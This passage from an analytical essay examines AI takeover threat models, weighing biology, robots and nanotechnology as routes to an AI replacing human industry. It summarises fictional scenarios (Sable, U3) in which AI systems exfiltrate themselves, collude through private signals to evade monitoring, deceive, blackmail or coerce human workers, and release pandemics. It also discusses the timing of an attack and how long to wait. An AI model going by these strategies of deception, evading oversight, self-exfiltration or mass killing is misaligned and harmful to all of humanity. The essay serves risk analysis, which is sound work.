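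Organisms might instead make ordinary chips. Some algae build intricate shells out of silica, the main ingredient of sand, but turning silica into silicon takes a furnace at nearly 2,000°C. bhauth argues that enzymes could never work even at 200°C, because they need weak internal bonds that can shift, and heat would break those bonds. Some transistors don't need silicon. Swedish researchers made one in 2023 by filling balsa wood with a plastic that conducts electricity, but it took about five seconds to switch on, and the tree supplied only the wood.

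The claim that AI computations cannot move into living material is therefore too strong. DNA can store the information, and brains show that living tissue can think. But no one has shown how to combine the two in a system that could run an existing AI, and experiments so far are very far from doing so.

Cotra imagines this happening late, after an AI civilisation has become enormous and outgrown one source of materials after another. Its "code", she writes, might then run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is a guess about the distant result of AI research, and it does little to explain how an AI could survive its first ten years without people.

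Cotra suggested in her conversation with Lee that partly biological machines might arrive before capable robots, a possibility that could matter sooner. In that scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct humans and robots to do the laboratory research. People would still do part of the work, so the AI would need them until the new technology could also supply its computers.

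### Is biology already near the limit?

If designed organisms can't build computers, proponents of nanotechnology might say that an AI would need something better than biology. bhauth disputes that anything much better is possible. *grey goo is unlikely* defines "nanobots" as microscopic machines that copy themselves and are superior to all biological life because they work in some fundamentally different way. It argues that each proposed difference is impossible, useless or already present in cells.

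In bhauth's central argument, a machine that copies itself has to make many different molecules, so it must cause some chemical reactions and prevent others. bhauth thinks this takes flexible organic molecules that grip their targets and change shape, as enzymes do. Such molecules work best in water and at moderate temperatures, where everything shakes violently, so a rigid arm with a floppy tool at its end could not place atoms reliably. The machine would therefore need enzymes and something like a ribosome to make them, and the arms would be useful only for building more arms.

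bhauth also thinks that a microscopic machine could not grow diamond. The reactions need very unstable molecules and a high vacuum, and a tiny machine could not keep gas from leaking in whenever it moved materials in or out. Yudkowsky had suggested that evolution failed to produce diamond bones only because several mutations would have had to occur together. bhauth replies that bones contain calcium phosphate for a good reason, which is that its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them.

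One reader objected that enzymes often join carbon atoms, for instance when they make fats, so they might be able to build diamond one atom at a time. bhauth answered that each carbon atom in diamond is attached to four others, and that the fourth bond is especially hard to make because the usual reactions need some freedom to rearrange the other three. The reader agreed that the task would be very hard for enzymes but still thought a few routes might be possible.

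Other readers were less convinced. One complained that bhauth considers changes one at a time, when several made together might solve each other's problems. For example, a machine powered by electricity would not need the energy-carrying molecules that cells use. Another pointed to computer simulations of rigid tools that place carbon on diamond and look nothing like enzymes. bhauth had already addressed such tools in the post, objecting that they need a high vacuum.

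In CBN's experiments, rigid tools place carbon atoms without enzymes, so flexible molecules are not the only way to control a reaction. But the tools work in a large vacuum chamber that people built. bhauth's argument is therefore strong against a free-living replicator, which has to carry its own vacuum, and much weaker against a factory like Drexler's, which could sit inside a sealed chamber of any size.

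If bhauth is right, a replicator that spread through the open air would have to be something like a bacterium, which might kill people but couldn't make chips. Only a molecular factory might still make chips. One commenter suggests using biology to multiply quickly and "dry" nanotechnology to make valuable things such as computers. bhauth accepts that a superintelligent AI might have other ways to take over or kill most of humanity.

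### Where does nanotechnology end and biology begin?

Whether engineered biology is a counterexample to the claim that only molecular nanotechnology could do both depends partly on what counts as molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people might call very small machines biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between, depending on how small they are, how closely they resemble anything in nature, and whether they need water. A commenter in *For FAI* calls life "a wonderful example of self-assembling molecular nanotechnology".

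Even if molecular nanotechnology is defined as placing molecules in designed positions, it is unclear whether engineered biology qualifies. A ribosome reading a designed gene controls only the order in which amino acids are joined, and the chain then folds into its final shape by itself. An assembler would control the position of each part directly. But a cell could use designed proteins to lay down a harder material in a chosen pattern, and it would be hard to say whether that cell met the definition.

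If designed organisms count as molecular nanotechnology, the uniqueness claim is easier to defend, because its closest alternative becomes an example of it. But the claim then covers everything from reprogrammed algae to diamond machines, which makes it less useful to both groups who rely on it. Sceptics can no longer dismiss nanotechnology as fanciful, since living cells are nanotechnology and already exist. People who want to know which technology to watch would have to watch most of modern biology.

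If designed organisms don't count as molecular nanotechnology, they are the strongest potential counterexample among single technologies because they come closest to being able to both kill humanity and replace its industry, but they are not yet an actual counterexample. An AI could combine them with salvaged chips, or with robots that run chip factories, and biology would then supply fuel, chemicals and timber. To refute the claim on its own, engineered biology would have to grow a computer that could run the AI.

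## Does an AI need both abilities at the same moment?

Robots, salvaged machines and engineered biology could each supply part of what an AI would need to operate without people, but probably not by the time it first had a weapon that could kill nearly everyone. Premise 2 is that an AI must have the weapon and the means to replace human industry at the same time. If that premise is false, a slow route to replacing human industry may be good enough, and the AI has no special need for molecular nanotechnology.

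### The dangers of a gap

People can try to switch off an AI that depends on them, but this may be hard. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a very capable AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop it. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI agents responsible and shut down the computers they use. OpenAI overhauled its defences after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it wants to make shutting down severe problems fully automatic. If such defences work, an AI that revealed itself too early could lose the computers it runs on before it had built its own.

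People would also have to know what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. An AI could gain time by making its attack look like the work of a government or a criminal gang. The disguise might last for weeks, but it would be much harder to keep up for the years it might take to build an industry.

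An AI that attacked before it could defend itself would also risk retaliation. The crew of a nuclear submarine can stay underwater for months, out of reach of any disease on land, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of targets. An AI with only a few data centres could lose them all.

Nate Soares gives another reason for an AI to get rid of people quickly. If humanity has built one superintelligence, it could build another, which might be a match for the first even if people alone were not. Soares thinks it would probably be easier to kill everybody than to watch them all closely enough to stop them from building one.

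This is a good reason for an AI to kill people at some point, but a weaker reason to kill them before it can manage without them. Building a superintelligence currently takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a small number of highly skilled teams. An AI that controlled the chips and the teams could leave miners and electricians alone.

### How long could an AI afford to wait?

Suppose an AI has to wait some years before it can replace human industry, and each year it runs the same risk that people or a rival AI will defeat it. The table shows its chance of avoiding defeat for the whole wait.

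| Risk of defeat each year | 3-year wait | 10-year wait | 30-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 94 per cent | 82 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 86 per cent | 60 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 73 per cent | 35 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 51 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The AI would have to compare these figures with its chance of surviving if it attacked at once and lived on salvage. If that chance were 30 per cent, waiting ten years would be better at a yearly risk of 10 per cent but worse at 20 per cent. Nanotechnology that could both kill and manufacture would be valuable because it could shorten the wait to months or weeks. But an AI without it could still choose between two risky plans, so Premise 2 is true only if both are almost certain to fail.

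The yearly risk would also change over time. AI companies often replace their leading models, so a model might have very little time and might gamble on an early attack. It would have much less reason to hurry if it could pass its goals on to its successor. The risk would fall further if the AI gained power over the people who might stop it.

### People as the AI's workforce

An AI might take power first and let people go on doing the physical work. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an early account of how this could happen. To show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, he assumed AI systems only about as capable as a person working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the computers that trained the first one could then run several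 hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would be equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

People could still unplug those computers, so the AI systems in Karnofsky's account look for somewhere safe to run. They might deceive, blackmail or pay people to rent servers and land for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its machines for themselves. They might also sincerely promise to treat their helpers well once they were in charge. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so by his standard the AI systems could defeat humanity and still have people working for them.

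Paying people would be the easiest way for an AI to get a large workforce. Most of the people who keep AI running today, such as copper miners and power-station engineers, do it for wages, and few of them think about where the copper or electricity goes. If an AI came to own the mine, the miners would not have to know. But governments can freeze bank accounts and seize property, so an AI that relied on money would also need political protection.

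Persuasion would produce fewer helpers but more loyal ones. In "If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that people have secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA. They think a superintelligence would then find another way to act, such as founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory.

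To coerce people, an AI would need weapons and a way to watch them. Human dictators have to recruit guards, who may change sides, but an AI could use copies of itself. If it needed 50 million workers, 300 million copies could give each worker six full-time supervisors, although those copies could do little else. The copies would see and hear only what cameras and microphones could pick up, and the AI would still need robots or loyal people to carry out its threats.

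Which of these methods could work depends heavily on how many people the AI needs. Cotra's worry about coerced helpers and defectors applies if a few thousand are enough. Lee doubts that so few could ever be enough, but says in a conversation with Cotra that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, since it could keep repairing or replacing them.

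Lee thinks that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and took its orders through earpieces, and that this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Like Cotra, he therefore expects a period in which an AI could direct the world's work but not do all of it. Lee doubts that people would put up with taking orders this way, but they would be more likely to refuse an open dictatorship than a well-paid job with an employer they never met.

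The number of helpers also affects secrecy. Suppose each person who knows the AI's real plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of exposing it. The chance of exposure within a year is about 10 per cent if 100 people know and 63 per cent if 1,000 know, and exposure is almost certain if 10,000 know. An AI would therefore have reason to tell very few of its helpers the real plan.

### Sable: a plague that spares the workforce

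Two stories published in 2025 describe an AI that attacks before it can replace human industry. Both are useful as arguments because they have to show who keeps the AI running at each stage, though neither is a forecast.

The first comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as retold in SuperSummary's study guide. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself and gets access to 2,000 GPUs. It makes money through scams and by posing as remote workers. It also promotes robotics research and keeps some advanced robots in a barn, but people still run all the world's industry. To hold back rivals, Sable corrupts other companies' training runs and puts faults in their chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their computers have no outside connection.

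Sable then arranges the release of a virus that is not meant to kill everybody. According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Sable rejects a weapon that would kill everybody, because Sable could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. The virus causes what seems to be a mild cold and, about a month later, several kinds of cancer. Every GPU in the world is used to run Sable-mini, a smaller version of Sable that needs an hour to propose a treatment for each patient, so Sable can choose whom to save.

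In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, has died six months after the outbreak. So many jobs are empty that nobody resists automation any more. The cancers come back the following year, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version, notes that the book's pandemic has several waves.

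Nanotechnology appears only after these events, when Sable is three years old, has learned to redesign itself without changing its goals, and has become superintelligent. In about a week it develops molecular factories that are better than ribosomes. The remaining people die either because Sable kills them or as a side effect of its growth, which may include boiling the oceans to cool its fusion reactors.

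The two summaries differ slightly on who is running industry when this happens. In SuperSummary, a dwindling number of people still work alongside the robots. Astral Codex Ten says that Sable stops needing people once it has enough robots or nanotechnology, whichever comes first. In that version, robots could substitute for nanotechnology even at the end of the story.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would need such a long middle period. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone almost directly to superintelligence and nanotechnology. Sable would then have depended on people for a much shorter time.

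### U3: a war, a plague and a captive workforce

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a more violent story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. He calls it his worst nightmare and says he does not expect progress to be so fast. In the story, a company called OpenEye uses copies of its AI, U3, to monitor one another. The copies learn to recognise each other by private signals and stop reporting anything, and U3 takes control of the company's data centres.

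U3 sets up biotechnology companies with real employees, who follow instructions through earbuds and believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It then tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range conventional missiles, so that they will have less to retaliate with. Two weeks into the war it releases a mixture of pathogens, some of them mirror organisms. (The war starts in July 2026 and the plague in June, so the story's dates conflict.)

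By this time U3 has hidden bases on every major continent, stocked with batteries, AI hardware, excavators and weapons. It has almost no robot workers, so it staffs the bases with members of criminal groups and cults, whom it has vaccinated or given protective suits. They begin by making simple products such as radios, cameras and vaccines. Anyone who talks of rebellion disappears. U3 also offers vaccines and resistant crops to governments that surrender. Russia accepts, and the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. The two countries also attack U3's bases, but many of these are decoys.

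Only 3 per cent of humanity is alive in January 2027. U3's soldiers collect survivors, and industry recovers under U3's direction. U3 is building nuclear power stations by 2029, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers and it no longer needs people. It could kill the rest, but a trace of its early moral training remains, so it keeps them in glass domes. The story's nearest thing to nanotechnology is the set of molecular tools that U3's laboratories use to make the mirror organisms, while robots and ordinary factories do everything else.

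| | Sable | U3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs industry before the attack | People | People, apart from a few hidden bases |
| Who runs it afterwards | People and more and more robots | Recruits and survivors, then mostly robots |
| Time from the attack to independence | About two and a half years | About five years |
| When people die | A tenth in six months, everyone by the end | 97 per cent within about seven months, the rest spared |
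| Where nanotechnology enters | After superintelligence, to replace older industry | Only in making the pathogens |

### How believable are the gaps?

One reader of Clymer's story objected that 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain the industry U3 needs. Three per cent is about 240 million people, several times Cotra's guess of tens of millions, so there would be enough survivors, but they might not have the right skills. If 20 people in the world know how to do a certain repair, and each has a 3 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 54 per cent chance that all 20 die. An industry that relied on hundreds of such skills would lose about half of them. U3 would have preserved more of these skills by vaccinating engineers instead of cult members.

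The AI's large stock of hardware would help, since it could rely on that while it rebuilt. But the plan also depends on winning a war against two nuclear powers that can see some of the AI's bases from space. Clymer thinks a superintelligence would succeed, and says that readers who find a flaw should remember how much cleverer than him it would be. That is a reasonable warning against relying on any one flaw, but it doesn't show that the plan would work.

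Sable's plague leaves many more skilled people alive, and Sable can decide which of them to treat first. The plan's weakness is that people must keep trusting the AI for more than two years while surviving scientists study a virus that looks artificial. In the book, a researcher takes the blame, and there are records of his own AI model repeatedly warning him against the work. The police might accept this explanation, but every rival company and intelligence agency would have to accept it too.

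Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, thinks the Sable story is needlessly dramatic. On Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he expects investors to compete to build automated factories for a superintelligence, so it wouldn't need hacking or a plague to get them. If he is right, the AI could get through the gap most easily by being useful and waiting, and both stories make the gap look more dangerous than it would have to be.

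### Would an AI kill people once it no longer needed them?

An AI that had robots for all its work might still leave people alive, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, and that most remaining horses are kept because people like them. They argue that a superintelligence would keep people only if it found them useful or cared about them. People would not stay useful, because it could find better uses for the same matter and energy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would care about people even a little.

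Others think that even slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare them. On one rough estimate, killing everyone would increase the resources available to an AI by between a trillionth and a billionth, and keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. An AI with a trace of concern for people, like U3, might accept the small loss and the delay. Soares replies that giving an AI a small but lasting concern for people is almost as hard as making it share human values completely. This disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have, so better robots or nanotechnology would not settle it.

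### An AI that does not expect to survive

An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI wants to survive and knows that it can't without them. It might not care about surviving because it is following the orders of people who want everybody dead, or because it expects its developers to delete it soon anyway. Or its goal might need no upkeep. For example, if it only wanted to make sure that nobody ever undid some piece of work, it would not need power stations once everybody was dead.

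As AI Impacts argued, most AI systems without long-term goals would probably have little reason to kill people, but one system that did have a reason would be enough to pose the threat.

People also could not count on every AI to judge its own abilities correctly. An AI might believe it could run a chip factory because it had succeeded in simulations, and find out too late that real machines behave differently. If there were 20 powerful AI systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing it could manage without people, the chance that at least one believed it would be 64 per cent. That system would still need a reason to attack and a weapon, and the other 19 might stop it.

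An AI of either kind needs only the ability to kill, but one that used an ordinary pathogen might not last long enough to hunt down the survivors.

### Loss of control, extinction and a surviving AI

An AI could take control of humanity's future without either ability. It would need enough money, influence or force to make people obey, or to stop them from switching it off. Being able to kill on a large scale would make its threats more effective, but it wouldn't need to replace human industry if people kept running the power stations. Such a takeover might still be very deadly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as low-effort and very speculative, predicts that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AI systems took over, but that literal extinction is unlikely.

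To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill everyone, not just nearly everyone, but it would not have to replace human industry. Cotra says self-sufficiency seems necessary for AI systems to drive humanity extinct. This is a sensible assumption about an AI that has plans for after humanity is gone, but it is too strong for one that does not care what happens to it or has misjudged its position. Such an AI would need only a weapon that reached everyone, or machines that ran long enough to kill the survivors.

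An AI needs both abilities to kill everyone and survive, but it need not gain them at the same time. It could become able to replace human industry years before it attacks, as in AI 2027, or years after the first deaths, as in the Sable story, provided that enough people stayed alive and working in the meantime. By the time it kills the last people whose work it needs, it must be able to do that work itself or have enough spare parts and chips to last until it can.
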